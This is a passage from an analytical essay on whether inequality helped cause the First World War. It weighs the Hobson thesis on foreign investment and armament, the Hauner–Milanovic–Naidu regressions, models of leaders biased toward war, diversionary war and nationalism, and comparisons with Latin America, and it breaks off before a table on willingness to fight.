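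Turchin's data and method have also drawn heavy criticism. American history since 1780 contains only about two of the long waves he describes, and almost any two waves will match some combination of variables. Nobody recorded elite overproduction directly, so he relies on stand-ins such as the numbers of lawyers and millionaires, and a different choice could give a different curve. In 2021 Turchin and his co-authors retracted an article in *Nature* about religion and the growth of complex societies, after Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that its conclusion depended on how it treated missing data. Records of past political crises also have many gaps, though the article did not cover such crises. Turchin deserves some credit for forecasting in 2010 that instability in the United States would grow over the following decade, but one successful forecast does little to confirm a theory that covers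 several centuries.

### Local comparisons and national politics

A more basic objection to the local studies is that they measure only differences between places, while war is a national decision. Suppose cheap grain made the most exposed German counties 6 points more nationalist, and even the least exposed counties 5 points more nationalist because everyone read about ruined farmers in the same newspapers. A comparison between these counties would find an effect of 1 point and miss the other 5.

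Something like this could well have happened. The SPD's vote share rose almost everywhere, from near zero to almost 15% in rural districts and from below 10% to above 30% in industrial ones. Its one serious setback came in 1907, when nationalist campaigning over the colonies turned voters against it across the country. Comparing constituencies removes most of the general rise and would also remove most of a nationwide swing like the one in 1907.

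Migration also makes discontent harder to measure by county. A farm labourer who lost his job in East Prussia and moved to Berlin, where he voted socialist, no longer affected election results in his old county. That county looked calm because the people with the most reason to be angry had left. He was probably better off in Berlin than he would have been at home, so migration may have reduced discontent overall, but the absence of polarization in his old county does not prove that it did.

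Migration from the countryside to the cities also gave the voters who stayed behind more influence. Germany never redrew its parliamentary constituencies between 1871 and 1914, so rural areas lost no seats to the growing cities as people moved. The SPD won more votes than any other party from 1890 onwards but did not have the most seats until 1912. Labour mobility, which protected workers' incomes, thus helped the rural right keep its power in parliament.

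None of this shows that disruption pushed the whole country towards nationalism, because too much else changed in the same years, including the end of the ban on socialist organizations in 1890. The local studies do make it unlikely that people became more extreme in proportion to their own economic losses. Anyone who defends a national version of the argument has to explain how some people's losses changed the politics of others who had not suffered them.

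### Which kinds of division could lead to war

Socialist votes, strikes, welfare reform and aggressive nationalism all appear in accounts of a divided pre-war Europe, but they do not bear on the risk of war in the same way. The SPD opposed the arms race for most of this period, and its voters were hardly calling for war with France. The party's growth counts as polarization, at least judging by its programme, which called for the abolition of private property. That growth could have made war more likely if it frightened the German government into seeking a victory abroad, but whether it did depends on what ministers and generals thought.

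Strikes are a poor measure of how close a country is to breaking down, because they can increase when workers are desperate or when they expect to win. In neutral Sweden, strikes accompanied more jobs and better prospects.

Welfare reform is better seen as a way to ease political division than as a sign of it, but it did not make Britain peaceful. The Liberal government that introduced pensions also agreed to build eight new battleships in response to the German fleet, and it took the country to war in 1914.

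Aggressive nationalism is the most directly connected with war, but the four studies contain the least evidence about it. Bräuer and colleagues used votes for radical right-wing parties, which exclude nationalists who voted for mainstream parties. Scheve and Serlin found more hostility to immigrants but did not measure hostility to Germany. Better measures would be local membership of the German Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet, or the number of anti-German articles in the 480 British newspapers that Scheve and Serlin searched for "unemployment".

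## Foreign investment by the rich as a cause of armament and war

Inequality might lead to war through foreign investment, without first turning voters against each other. If the rich invest their savings abroad, their governments may arm to protect those investments and come into conflict with other governments doing the same. This is called the Hobson thesis, after the English economist John A. Hobson, who published it in 1902, the year Britain finished conquering two southern African republics in the Boer War.

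### From unequal incomes to rival empires

Hobson (1902) built his argument in *Imperialism* on the fact that rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people do. Suppose workers save 5% of any extra income and the rich save 50%. If £100 moves from workers to the rich, total savings rise by £45 and shops sell £45 less. More money is then available to build factories, but demand for their products has fallen, so some of the savings cannot earn a decent return at home.

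The owners of these savings therefore invest abroad. British investors had far more at stake overseas than exporters did. By Hobson's estimate, foreign investments earned them £90–100 million a year, while profits on all of Britain's foreign and colonial trade were about £18 million.

People who lend to an unstable country charge high interest because it may not repay. If their own government then sends warships or annexes the country, the risk falls, but the lenders go on collecting the high interest while taxpayers pay for the ships. Hobson thought that Britain as a whole lost money on its new colonies but kept acquiring them because those who gained, such as investors, shipbuilders and arms manufacturers, were few and well organized, while each taxpayer lost only a little. Jackson and Morelli describe a similar problem, which they call political bias, but in their account the skewed incentives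 belong to the leaders themselves rather than to investors who influence the government. When several governments act for their investors, they end up competing for the same territory.

Hobson believed that reform at home would stop imperialism. Higher wages, or taxes on the rich to pay for public services, would turn surplus savings into spending. He called trade unions and socialism the "natural enemies of Imperialism" for that reason.

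Marxists adopted the idea of surplus capital but put less weight on inequality. In *Finance Capital* (1910), Hilferding argued that banks and industrial cartels were merging into a single interest. Tariffs were dividing the world market into national territories, and a larger territory allowed larger factories and lower costs, so the banks and cartels had a reason to want their country to expand. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg thought capitalist economies needed outlets in societies that were not yet capitalist. Few such societies remained, and she expected the struggle over them to become more violent.

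In *Imperialism, The Highest Stage of Capitalism*, Lenin (1916) rejected Hobson's remedy. He argued that if capitalism used its surplus to raise the living standards of the masses, "it would not be capitalism". He also thought that capitalist countries inevitably develop at different speeds, so no division of the world between them could last. This shifts the explanation from inequality towards uneven growth between countries.

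Surplus capital does not have to lead to rivalry, however. Karl Kautsky, the German socialist theorist, suggested that the great capitalists might combine into one worldwide trust and exploit poorer countries together. Nikolai Bukharin, a Bolshevik, thought this was possible only in theory.

The economist Branko Milanovic revived the Hobson thesis in *Global Inequality* (2016) to explain why inequality fell so far after 1914. He argued that high inequality had helped cause the war that reduced it. In his account, investing surplus savings profitably required "physical control of a place" and keeping competitors out "even at the cost of a war". His later paper with Thomas Hauner and Suresh Naidu, which uses a formal model and new data, does not need such a strong assumption.

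### How inequality could pay for a navy

Hauner and colleagues model a single rich country. Capitalists receive a share *α* of national income *y* and save a fraction *s* of what they receive. Nobody else saves, so total savings are *sαy*. Because credit markets work badly, savers earn different returns at home, spread evenly from a lowest rate *c* to a highest rate *c* + *φ*. All of them can earn *R* abroad, minus a premium *ρ* for the risk of default or confiscation.

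Savers invest abroad whenever *R* − *ρ* is more than they could earn at home. The amount that goes abroad is therefore

*K* = *sαy* × (*R* − *ρ* − *c*) / *φ*

and the savers' total gain, compared with leaving the money at home, is

*S* = *sαy* × (*R* − *ρ* − *c*)² / 2*φ*

Suppose national income is 100 and savings are 10. Domestic returns are spread evenly from 2% to 6%, and foreign investments pay 7% with a risk premium of 3 percentage points. The foreign return after allowing for risk is 4%, which is higher than half of the domestic returns, so 5 goes abroad. Those savers gain 1 percentage point on average, or 0.05 in total. If armed force cuts the risk premium to 2 points, three-quarters of the savings go abroad and the total gain more than doubles, to about 0.11.

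The government chooses its military spending *W* to make *S* − *W* as large as possible. Each extra pound spent on arms reduces the risk premium, but by less than the pound before. The government stops where

−*ρ*′(*W*) × *K* = 1

which means that the last pound spent on arms adds exactly one pound to investors' gains. Greater inequality raises *α*, which increases both savings and the amount invested abroad. The same reduction in risk is then worth more, so the government buys more arms. In the example, if savings were 15 instead of 10, cutting the risk premium would be worth 0.09 instead of 0.06.

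Hauner and colleagues' argument requires only a large pool of savings, some of whose owners cannot find good investments at home. They take no position on Hobson's belief that poor workers bought too little. Inequality matters in their model only because it increases total savings, so a middle class that saved as much would have the same effect.

The model also leaves out the most distinctive part of Hobson's theory, that a government may arm at a loss to the nation for the benefit of a few investors. The model's government never does this because it counts every pound of military spending as a cost. Hauner and colleagues set domestic politics aside, arguing that most of the belligerents were autocratic or let few people vote. Their model has only one armed country, so it can explain a large navy but not a war, as they acknowledge.

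### Who owned foreign assets and what they earned

Most of the economic evidence concerns Britain, France and Germany. Net foreign assets are what a country's residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in it.

| | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net foreign assets in 1870, % of GDP | 83 | 97 | about 0 |
| Net foreign assets just before the war, % of GDP | 181 | 112 | about 50 |
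| Extra yearly return on foreign bonds, percentage points | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Average share of population in the armed forces, % | 0.88 | 1.54 | 1.09 |

British foreign assets doubled to 166% of GDP by 1892, dipped later in the 1890s, then rose again until the war. Germany's grew quickly to about 50% of GDP by the mid-1880s but never went much higher. Britain, which had by far the most foreign assets to protect, had the smallest share of its people under arms, although that figure excludes the large Indian army, and Britain relied mainly on its navy.

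The rich almost certainly owned most of these assets. Milanovic reports that among Parisians who died in 1912, foreign assets made up about 14% of the wealth of the richest 5% and 8% of the wealth of those between the 85th and 90th percentiles. People below the 70th percentile had none. The true figure for the richest group is probably higher, because the published data exclude the top 1% to protect their anonymity. In Britain, foreign assets made up at least a fifth of the estates left by roughly the richest 7% throughout the period from 1870 to 1902, and almost a third by the end.

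Foreign investments also paid better than domestic ones. For Britain and Germany, the table compares the return on the country's own bonds with the simple average return on bonds from 14 other countries, both after inflation. For France, it compares foreign bonds issued in Paris with a domestic French bond. The British gap was slightly smaller, at 1.6 points a year, for investors who bought only colonial bonds. French investors earned 2.2 points more on foreign shares than on French bonds, though part of that gap is the usual difference between returns on shares and bonds.

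Higher returns may just compensate investors for higher risk, so Hauner and colleagues also compared Sharpe ratios, which divide an investment's return above that of a safe asset by how much its return fluctuates. If a safe asset pays 2%, a bond that pays 6% with typical swings of 8 points has a ratio of 0.5. One that pays 4% with swings of 2 points has a ratio of 1, so it offers more return for its risk. Using records of 703 securities collected by the economic historian Michael Edelstein, they found that foreign and colonial bonds had higher ratios than British ones in almost every period except the early to mid-1890s. The results for shares in colonial companies were much less consistent, and these shares did worse than British ones during the Boer War.

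The Sharpe ratio can miss the risk of rare disasters. French savers earned good returns on Russian bonds for decades before the Bolsheviks repudiated the debt in 1918. Some of the apparent advantage of foreign bonds before 1914 may have been compensation for this kind of risk.

Governments could also use force to make these investments safer. The economists Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier counted 12 occasions between 1870 and 1913 when creditor countries sent or threatened to send gunboats to a debtor, or took over its finances. In 1902–03, for example, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela until it agreed to pay. Mitchener and Weidenmier found that such measures reduced the estimated chance of default by about 60% on average and the risk premium by about 2 percentage points.

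Hauner and colleagues found an effect of similar size in southern Africa. After Britain conquered the two Boer republics, the extra interest on their bonds fell by about 2 percentage points relative to that on the bonds of two neighbouring British colonies. The comparison is fairly convincing because all four territories faced similar economic conditions. But the gain hardly explains the decision to fight, since the Boer War was the longest and most expensive war Britain fought between the defeat of Napoleon and 1914.

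### Did inequality produce the foreign assets?

The evidence that inequality increased foreign investment is much weaker. Hauner and colleagues used 27 observations from Britain, Germany and the United States, and found that each additional Gini point was associated with a ratio of net foreign assets to GDP about 8.3 points higher. With country fixed effects, the figure falls to 5.9.

Their theory is mainly about wealth, though, and the result for wealth almost disappears with country fixed effects. Across Britain, France and the United States, an extra percentage point of wealth owned by the richest tenth was associated with 12.2 more points of foreign assets without fixed effects but only 0.8 with them, and the smaller estimate is of borderline statistical significance. Countries where wealth was more concentrated owned more abroad, but with only three countries, there could be many other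 reasons for that.

Another problem with the higher income estimate is that it depends heavily on differences between countries, and most of the gap between the British and German Ginis disappears in comparable social tables. The remaining one-point gap is far too small to explain why Britain owned more than three times as much abroad as Germany, relative to GDP.

The changes in Britain do not fit either. Its income Gini fell by about 2 points between the 1860s and the eve of the war. At 8.3 points of foreign assets per Gini point, this should have reduced its foreign assets by about 17% of GDP, but between 1870 and 1913 they grew by almost 100%. A defender of the Hobson thesis could reply that steady inequality produces new savings every year, so the stock of foreign assets can keep growing even if the Gini does not. That is reasonable, but the regression does not test this claim. Testing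 it would require comparing the level of inequality with the yearly flow of money abroad.

Causes other than inequality could account for much of the flow of capital abroad. The pseudonymous economic historian Pseudoerasmus points out in *Did inequality cause the First World War?* that top income shares in Britain, France and Germany were similar in the early twentieth century, yet Britain exported far more capital, at the peak almost half of its annual savings. Britain had already built most of its railways and had relatively few children and old people to support. The countries that received its money had too little capital and many more dependants. Alan Taylor and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1994 that this demographic difference could explain perhaps two-thirds of British capital flows.

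Earlier foreign investment also helped fund new foreign investment. By 1870 Britain imported more goods than it exported, but its earnings from shipping, finance and existing investments abroad covered the difference and paid for new foreign investment as well. This undermines Hobson's picture of a Britain with more factories than it needed, although the earnings still went mostly to rich people who could afford to reinvest them.

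Edelstein's work gives Hobson more support. He concluded that the British foreign investment booms of 1877–90 and 1903–13 happened because people wanted to save more than businesses wanted to invest at home. A more equal Britain would plausibly have saved less and sent less abroad, as Pseudoerasmus accepts. But nobody has shown that inequality was the main reason for the capital exports, and the three-country regressions cannot show this.

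### Did foreign assets produce larger armed forces?

Hauner and colleagues have better data for the next step, with 184 yearly observations from six countries (Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Denmark and Sweden) between 1870 and 1913. They used country fixed effects and allowed for anything that affected all six countries in the same year. The coefficient on net foreign assets is 0.005, and it stays between 0.004 and 0.005 when they control for income per head, total wealth and democracy. They found a similar relationship with warship tonnage.

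The outcome in this regression is the logarithm of the armed forces' share of the population. Ten extra points of foreign assets therefore add 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 to the logarithm, which means about 5% more soldiers and sailors relative to population. In Germany, this would raise the average share from 1.09% to about 1.15%. (The paper puts the increase at "0.05 percent", which makes sense only as percentage points of the population. Milanovic's own summary converts it to about 5%.)

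If a one-point rise in the Gini coefficient adds 8.3 points of foreign assets, and each of those points adds about 0.5% to the number of soldiers relative to population, then the one-point rise would add roughly 4% (8.3 × 0.005 = 0.042). With the lower estimate of 5.9 points of foreign assets, it would add about 3%.

This calculation is only an illustration. The two estimates come from different countries and years, and the first rests on just 27 observations. The second has a standard error of 0.002, so the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.009, which would put the combined effect between about 1% and 8% even if the first estimate were exact. Multiplying the estimates would give the effect of inequality on armament only if both were causal, and Hauner and colleagues say that their correlations "should be taken as suggestive".

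Armament could easily have caused foreign investment, rather than the other way around. In their own model, arms make foreign investment safer and so attract more of it. Foreign assets and armed forces would then grow together even if a government had armed for reasons unrelated to investors. A country that depended on imported food might also want a strong navy, whether or not its rich had invested abroad.

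The regression also omits Russia and Austria-Hungary, even though both were at the centre of the crisis in 1914. Russia had a huge army and borrowed heavily abroad, so it at least shows that a country could arm without foreign assets to defend. Because the method removes changes common to all six countries in a given year, it cannot explain an arms race in which they all built up together.

### Where the money went

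Investors put most of their foreign investment outside the colonies, which we would not expect if they had needed colonies. Less than 20% of British foreign investment was in the dependent colonies, which exclude self-governing dominions such as Canada and Australia. Around 80% of French and German foreign investment was in Europe, the United States and Latin America. In Lenin's own table, 23 billion of the 35 billion marks that France had invested abroad around 1910 were in Europe, mainly in loans to Russia.

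The share going to colonies was not growing quickly either, according to figures that Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback compiled for *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986). But Davis and Huttenback agreed with Hobson about who paid for the empire, concluding that it was a poor bargain for Britain as a whole and transferred money from middle-class taxpayers to wealthier investors. This suggests that Hobson was right about the domestic politics of empire, even if colonies were never the main outlet for British savings.

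Hauner and colleagues reply that their argument does not depend on colonies. An investor in Argentina benefits if the Royal Navy protects shipping and frightens other debtors into paying, whoever governs Argentina. Britain also held Egypt largely to control the route to India, so the value of one possession could be a reason to seize another. This reply works well for loans to weak states but much less well for the biggest borrowers. By 1913, American companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the foreign railway investment on the London Stock Exchange, and nobody expected Britain to use its navy to collect interest from the United States.

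The political scientist Jeffry Frieden made a related distinction in *International Investment and Colonial Control* (1994). A mine or plantation stays in one place and an army can seize or guard it, so its owners have much to gain from colonial rule. Force is less useful for protecting a factory that depends on its parent company's technology and management. On this view, the type of investment matters more than the total, but Hauner and colleagues' main measure, net foreign assets, combines all types.

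Investors also put money into rival countries' empires. French investors put money into South African mines and British-controlled Egypt, even while Britain and France came close to war over the upper Nile in 1898. German and French banks shared Turkish loans, and in 1905 Deutsche Bank and a French partner agreed to offer each other a quarter of certain contracts. Using a gunboat to make Venezuela pay its debts helped bondholders of every nationality. This pattern seems closer to the worldwide trust Kautsky described than to Lenin's struggle to divide the world.

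Pseudoerasmus also objects that several expanding empires had no surplus savings. Russia, Japan, Italy, Spain and Portugal were all net borrowers, and so was the United States until about 1896. Jo Michell, an economist at the University of the West of England, replied in the comments below the essay that Hobson, Luxemburg and Lenin never claimed that imperialism required surplus savings, only that surplus savings could lead to it. That is fair, but the thesis then does little to explain why Russia expanded. Austria-Hungary, which began the war, had virtually no overseas empire.

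French lending to Russia is a better example of foreign investment increasing the danger in 1914. Adam Tooze's *1914, the Urkatastrophe of the 20th century* describes how this money helped Russia grow stronger, while its expanding railways let it mobilize troops faster. German leaders came to believe that they would lose their military advantage by 1916 or 1917. But France wanted a strong ally against Germany, and the alliance directed the lending. Investors did not draw their government into it. The danger came from Russia's growing power, not from any need to protect French bonds.

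### Colonial quarrels and the war of 1914

The worst colonial disputes before 1914 were between countries that ended up on the same side. Britain quarrelled for decades with France over Africa and with Russia over Central Asia, yet they settled these disputes by agreement. Britain and Germany also compromised over the planned railway from Berlin to Baghdad, with Germany letting Britain control the eastern end. If competition for colonies had caused the war, Britain should have been more likely to fight France or Russia than Germany.

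Morocco is the most promising case for the Hobson thesis, because France and Germany confronted each other there in 1905 and 1911. The radical journalist H. N. Brailsford wrote of workers killing each other to decide whose financiers would exploit Moroccan peasants. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, in *Economic Imperialism*, thought Brailsford had misunderstood the governments, whose "measuring-stick was Power, not Profit". Pseudoerasmus likewise thinks Germany sent a gunboat in 1911 to demand compensation elsewhere, not to keep France out. Bargaining should also be able to settle a crisis over money or territory that can be divided, as it did both times.

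Milanovic replies that economic motives and national pride are hard to separate, since governments valued colonies partly for their raw materials and cheap labour. The settlements may also have caused resentment, and German leaders felt they had received too little. But resentment over status differs from the cause Hobson described, and it does not require an unequal society.

Financiers also had good reason to fear a great-power war, because London's bankers, insurers and shipping companies made their money from trade with Germany as well as France. Mark Harrison, an economic historian whom Pseudoerasmus quotes, concludes that business interests "favoured peace in all countries". The few ministers, monarchs and generals who chose war in 1914 did not consult business leaders.

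This does not quite contradict the thesis, since someone can want a strong navy without wanting war. It does rule out the version in which investors pushed for war itself. Naidu defends a more modest version in his reply to Pseudoerasmus. He argues that foreign investment led countries to build large armed forces. No organization like NATO existed to defend everyone's foreign assets, so each country had to rely on its own forces. Gunboats used to collect debts could also be used for other purposes, and Naidu argues that these large forces made "every other conflict turn into war more easily", whether it began over colonies, the Balkans or the Kaiser's fears.

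Most of the objections about colonies do not refute this version, but it is incomplete without a reason why larger forces make war more likely. Larger forces also make war more destructive, which should help to keep the peace in Fearon's bargaining model. In the earlier example of two states dividing a prize of 100, raising each side's losses from 10 to 20 would widen the range of peaceful settlements from 40–60 to 30–70.

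In this model, arms are dangerous when they reward striking first or create a commitment problem. Naidu hints at a commitment problem when he mentions that armed states cannot promise not to use their power. The Anglo-German naval race is the obvious candidate for such a problem, because ships that could protect trade could also threaten Britain's food supply. But Germany kept its new fleet mostly in the North Sea, where it was poorly placed to defend investments in Latin America or Turkey. Tooze also argues that Britain had already won the race by 1914.

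The more urgent competition was on land. In 1913 the German parliament agreed to enlarge the peacetime army from 736,000 to 890,000 men, an increase of 21%. Based on the coefficient of 0.005, and ignoring population growth, German foreign assets would have had to rise by about 38% of GDP to account for this increase, but they had hardly grown since the mid-1880s.

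## How inequality could change a government's incentive to fight

Foreign investment might explain why a country built a navy, but its government still had to decide to use it. Fearon's puzzle of why governments fight also remains, because two governments that foresee how a war would end can usually find a deal they both prefer to war. Inequality could make such a deal harder to reach if the people in charge expect to profit from a war that leaves their country as a whole worse off, or if they want a war for its effect on politics at home.

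### Leaders who profit from a losing war

Suppose a country has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the war will cost it 60 whether it wins or loses. On average it gains 50 and pays 60, so it loses 10. But suppose the group that runs the country would receive 10% of the prize and bear only 5% of the costs. The group expects to gain 5 and pay 3, so on average the war leaves it 2 better off.

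Jackson and Morelli measure political bias by dividing the group's share of the gains by its share of what is at risk. Here the bias is 10 / 5 = 2, and any bias above 60 / 50 = 1.2 would make the war attractive. A leader with a bias of 1 sees the same balance of risk and reward as the whole country. The bias can be below 1, for example if a president would probably lose office after a defeat.

In their full model, a war costs each country a fraction *C* of its wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction *G* of the loser's. If two countries are equally rich and equally likely to win, a leader with bias *B* wants war when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

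½ × *B* × *G* > *C* + ½ × *G*

If *C* is 10% and *G* is 40%, the bias has to be above 1.5.

Even if a leader wants a war, the other country may pay to avoid it. If each country has wealth of 100, an unbiased opponent expects a war to cost it 10, so it would pay up to 10 for peace. A leader with a bias of 2 would accept 5, and one with a bias of 3 would need the full 10. A leader with a bias above 3 would demand more than the opponent would pay, making war unavoidable. War is also unavoidable if both leaders have a bias above 1.5, because neither will pay to avoid a war they both want.

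In this model, two unbiased leaders never fight if they can pay each other and the recipient keeps the peace afterwards. Jackson and Morelli suggest this is why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming their leaders tend to be less biased. If nobody can enforce the recipient's promise to keep the peace, paying more can be worse than paying less. In one of their examples, a payment of 8 prevents a war but a payment of 10 does not, because the extra wealth raises the recipient's chance of winning to 75%.

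Even without inequality, ordinary citizens may want a leader who is biased towards war, because such a leader can extract concessions from other countries. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, and concludes that a country able to choose its leader will always pick a biased one. In this version, war sometimes comes only after a long delay, so a long peace like the one before 1914 does not rule out biased leaders.

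Inequality could also increase bias indirectly by helping populists into office. In *Populism and War*, Morelli, Mattozzi and Nakaguma model economic superpowers ruled by populists. They find that the risk of war between two states rises only if the states differ enough in military power and openness to trade.

### When inequality increases the bias

The rich can own much more of a country without its leaders becoming more biased, because bias depends only on the ratio of the ruling group's share of the gains to its share of the costs. In the first example, if the group's share of the costs doubles to 10% and its share of the gains doubles to 20%, the bias is still 2. If only its share of the costs doubles, the bias falls to 1, and the group expects to lose 1 instead of gaining 2. Its share of the costs could rise alone because the rich pay most of the taxes or own the ships, factories and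 bonds that a war would destroy.

Inequality increases the risk of war more when the rich collect the gains, perhaps through arms contracts or safer investments abroad, while the poor supply the soldiers and pay for the war through taxes on food. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether this was true of Germany. The richest Germans' share of income rose during the First World War, then collapsed after it. A rich German who expected a quick victory in 1914 would have seen a very different balance of personal gains and losses from one who foresaw hyperinflation and revolution. The theory depends on what people in power expected, which income statistics do not measure.

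In a democracy, inequality might instead bias poorer voters toward war. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley argues that if the rich pay most of the taxes and the military uses expensive equipment in place of many soldiers, ordinary voters get military power cheaply. Suppose everyone would gain equally from the war in the first example but pay for it in proportion to income. A voter who earns 90% of the average income has a bias of 1 / 0.9 = 1.1 and opposes the war. If growing inequality cuts that voter's income to 60% of the average, the bias rises to 1.7 and the voter supports it. The argument only holds if few voters expect to be killed, so it hardly applies to the mass conscript armies of 1914.

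Anderson, Getmansky and Hirsch-Hoefler (2018), in *Burden Sharing*, tested this idea with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions every few years. One question was whether war is sometimes necessary to obtain justice. They estimate that 30% of the poorest fifth of men and 49% of the richest fifth would agree where inequality was low, compared with 39% of both groups where it was high. They count this against Caverley, since the poor in unequal countries were no more likely to agree than the rich. It could also count in his favour, because the poor were more likely to agree where inequality was high than where it was low, while the rich were less likely to. The margins of error are too wide to show which reading is right.

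### War as a distraction

In 1982 Argentina's military government faced high inflation and growing protests. On 2 April it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, and crowds in Buenos Aires cheered the generals. Britain retook the islands ten weeks later, and the head of the government lost power within days. This is the standard example of a diversionary war, although the generals also badly misjudged whether Britain would fight.

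A leader might start such a war because people tend to rally behind their government in a crisis. War can also be a reasonable gamble for a leader who is likely to lose power anyway. If a war would raise a leader's chance of staying in office from 20% to 50%, the leader has a reason to fight. A leader with an 80% chance without a war has a strong reason not to, because the same war would lower that chance to 50%.

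Inequality matters because the obvious way to calm an angry public is to redistribute wealth, which a government that depends on the rich may be unwilling to do. But such a government could use force at home rather than go to war. Dzutsati (2022), in *Secessionist conflict as diversion from inequality*, argues that very unequal states prefer to suppress their outlying regions, because sharing wealth with one group prompts others to demand the same.

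A leader who wants to distract the public with a conflict abroad needs a suitable opponent, and that opponent may see it coming. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis studied 18 industrialized democracies between 1952 and 1988 and found no consistent link between a weak economy or an approaching election and aggressive behaviour abroad. They also found signs that other countries avoided confronting governments that had a reason to want a distraction. If such avoidance is common, leaders could be tempted to seek a diversion even though the statistics show little sign of it.

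Brulé and Williams (2009), in *Democracy and Diversion*, studied industrialized democracies from 1950 to 1997. They found that when the economy was weak, leaders with a minority in parliament or an undisciplined party were more likely to start disputes than leaders with a disciplined majority. They think this is because the weaker leaders struggled to pass economic reforms. Coalition governments were less likely to start disputes, since the parties shared the blame for the economy. So division may increase the risk of conflict by paralysing a parliament, which can also happen in an equal society.

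It is also unclear how much leaders gain from a diversion. Kiratli (2020) examined 389 elections in 27 democracies between 1950 and 2010. During serious military disputes, voters turned against left-wing governments and became only slightly more supportive of right-wing ones. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* (Alkon and Logan, 2025) reports a survey experiment in China that used material about the coronavirus and an economic slowdown to test whether discontent at home made people favour a more aggressive foreign policy. The material had strong effects of its own, but there was no evidence of the interaction the theory predicts.

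Scholars have found some evidence of diversion, but *Contentious Issues as Opportunities for Diversionary Behavior* notes that it depends on the type of regime, the opportunities to use force and whether the country has an established rival. Most studies also compare only starting a military dispute with not starting one, so they miss milder actions. A government can rouse the public with an ultimatum or a border quarrel, with much less loss of life and money than in a war. Reilly, in *The Institutional Effect*, argues that stronger political institutions let leaders manage with smaller diversions. A leader who wanted only public support would have had little reason to choose a war against several great powers at once.

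### Inequality and national pride

Governments might also respond to inequality by promoting nationalism, even if they have no plans for war. In *Diversionary Nationalism*, Solt (2011) proposed that unequal states encourage national pride to discourage people from noticing inequality and organizing against it. He combined surveys of national feeling from countries around the world over 25 years with estimates of their income inequality. After accounting for differences between individuals and between countries, he found more nationalism where inequality was higher.

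The correlation does not show that governments produced this pride. Shayo (2009) proposes instead that people choose whether to identify with their class or their nation, partly according to which gives them more status. Being poor carries little status, so the poor have more reason to identify with the nation. Shayo also found that people who identify with the nation tend to want less redistribution, and that democracies with more such people redistribute less. Nationalism could therefore be causing inequality, without the government encouraging either. *Inequality, Elite Messaging and National Pride* (2014) suggests that both theories may be partly right and that status and propaganda could reinforce each other.

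Anderson and colleagues provide a useful check on Solt's finding because they used country fixed effects. They estimate that, on a scale from 0 to 100, the pride of the poorest fifth of men rises from 81 to 86 between low and high inequality, while that of the richest fifth rises from 82 to 83. The larger increase among the poor fits Shayo's theory, but the difference between rich and poor is not statistically significant. Solt's basic finding holds, but the effect is small, even between very equal and very unequal countries.

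The pattern is different for ethnic inequality. *Ethnic Inequality and National Pride*, which uses surveys from 2010 to 2012, finds that political inequality between ethnic groups weakens national pride, while economic inequality between them has no similar effect. Wimmer's *Power and Pride* (2017) also finds less pride among ethnic groups that lacked political representation. This makes it harder to apply Solt's result to Austria-Hungary or Russia, where many people belonged to national minorities with little say in government.

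People who connect inequality with nationalism often have China in mind. Chen (2020), in *Trends in Economic Inequality and Its Impact on Chinese Nationalism*, notes that China's Gini coefficient rose from 32.5 in 1993 to 46.5 in 2016 while nationalism revived. But China also became far richer and more powerful in those years, which alone could have made people prouder. People can also be very proud of their country without wanting it to attack anyone.

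### Do unequal countries start more disputes?

Most statistical studies of diversion use economic growth, inflation or elections as signs of trouble at home, and very few test inequality directly. The clearest exception is *Disparity and Diversion* (2022), in which Long and Pickering found that more unequal democracies start more militarized interstate disputes. As they had expected, they found no such relationship in autocracies.

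This result supports the argument, but it fits poorly with the usual account of 1914. In Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, the monarch appointed the ministers and commanded the army. These countries were closer to autocracies than to modern democracies, and they were the first great powers to go to war. The result would apply better to Britain and France. It is also hard to reconcile with Jackson and Morelli's assumption that democratic leaders are less biased, unless fear of losing the next election causes the bias.

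Preparing for conflict may also make countries more unequal. Peltier (2025) reviewed studies from a range of countries and periods and concluded that most of the evidence shows military spending increasing inequality. However, *Panel data analysis of internal conflict and income inequality* finds that conflict with other countries has no noticeable effect on inequality in either rich or poor countries. Any reverse causation would therefore probably work more through military budgets than through the disputes themselves.

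Research on civil war is another reason to be cautious. Poor people who resent the rich in their own country have a much more direct reason to rebel than to attack a neighbouring country, so the effect of inequality should be easier to find in civil wars. Yet according to The Asia Foundation's *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict* (2020), decades of research on inequality between individuals and households produced inconclusive results. Researchers have firmly established only that national economic and political inequality between ethnic groups makes civil war more likely. Since the effect of income inequality on civil war is so hard to detect, a large effect on wars between states would be surprising.

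### Latin America

Latin America has long been one of the most unequal regions in the world, but its countries have seldom fought each other in the past hundred years. The worst exception was the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay in 1932–35. Neighbouring countries can therefore stay at peace for decades even when inequality within them is as high as it was in pre-war Britain.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. David Mares points out in *Violent Peace* that Latin American governments have often threatened each other with force but rarely gone to full-scale war. The region would therefore look much less peaceful in a study that counts disputes than in one that counts wars. The United States also discouraged some wars there, and mountains and jungle separated many potential opponents. The region was hardly peaceful in the nineteenth century either, when Paraguay fought Brazil,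 Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s and Chile fought Peru and Bolivia from 1879.

Inequality may have helped keep the peace in Latin America. In *Blood and Debt*, the sociologist Miguel Centeno argues that Latin American states were too weak to fight large wars. Their elites did not want to pay the taxes such wars required, and they feared their own country's poor more than neighbouring countries. That fear gave them good reason not to arm the poor.

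The Football War of 1969 is the best regional example of inequality contributing to a war. A few families owned much of El Salvador's farmland, and around 300,000 Salvadorans had moved to Honduras, many in search of land. Honduras began to expel them under a land reform, and El Salvador invaded. Inequality contributed to the war by driving people across a border. The fighting lasted about four days and was between two small states with weak armies.

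### Divided countries as weaker opponents

Centeno's argument points to a wider objection, that inequality and division may leave a country less able to fight. The World Values Survey asks people whether they would be willing to fight for their country if there were another war. Anderson and colleagues analysed the answers of about 117,000 men in 91 countries between 1981 and 2014, again comparing each country with its own past. They then estimated how many would say yes at the lowest and highest levels of inequality in the data:

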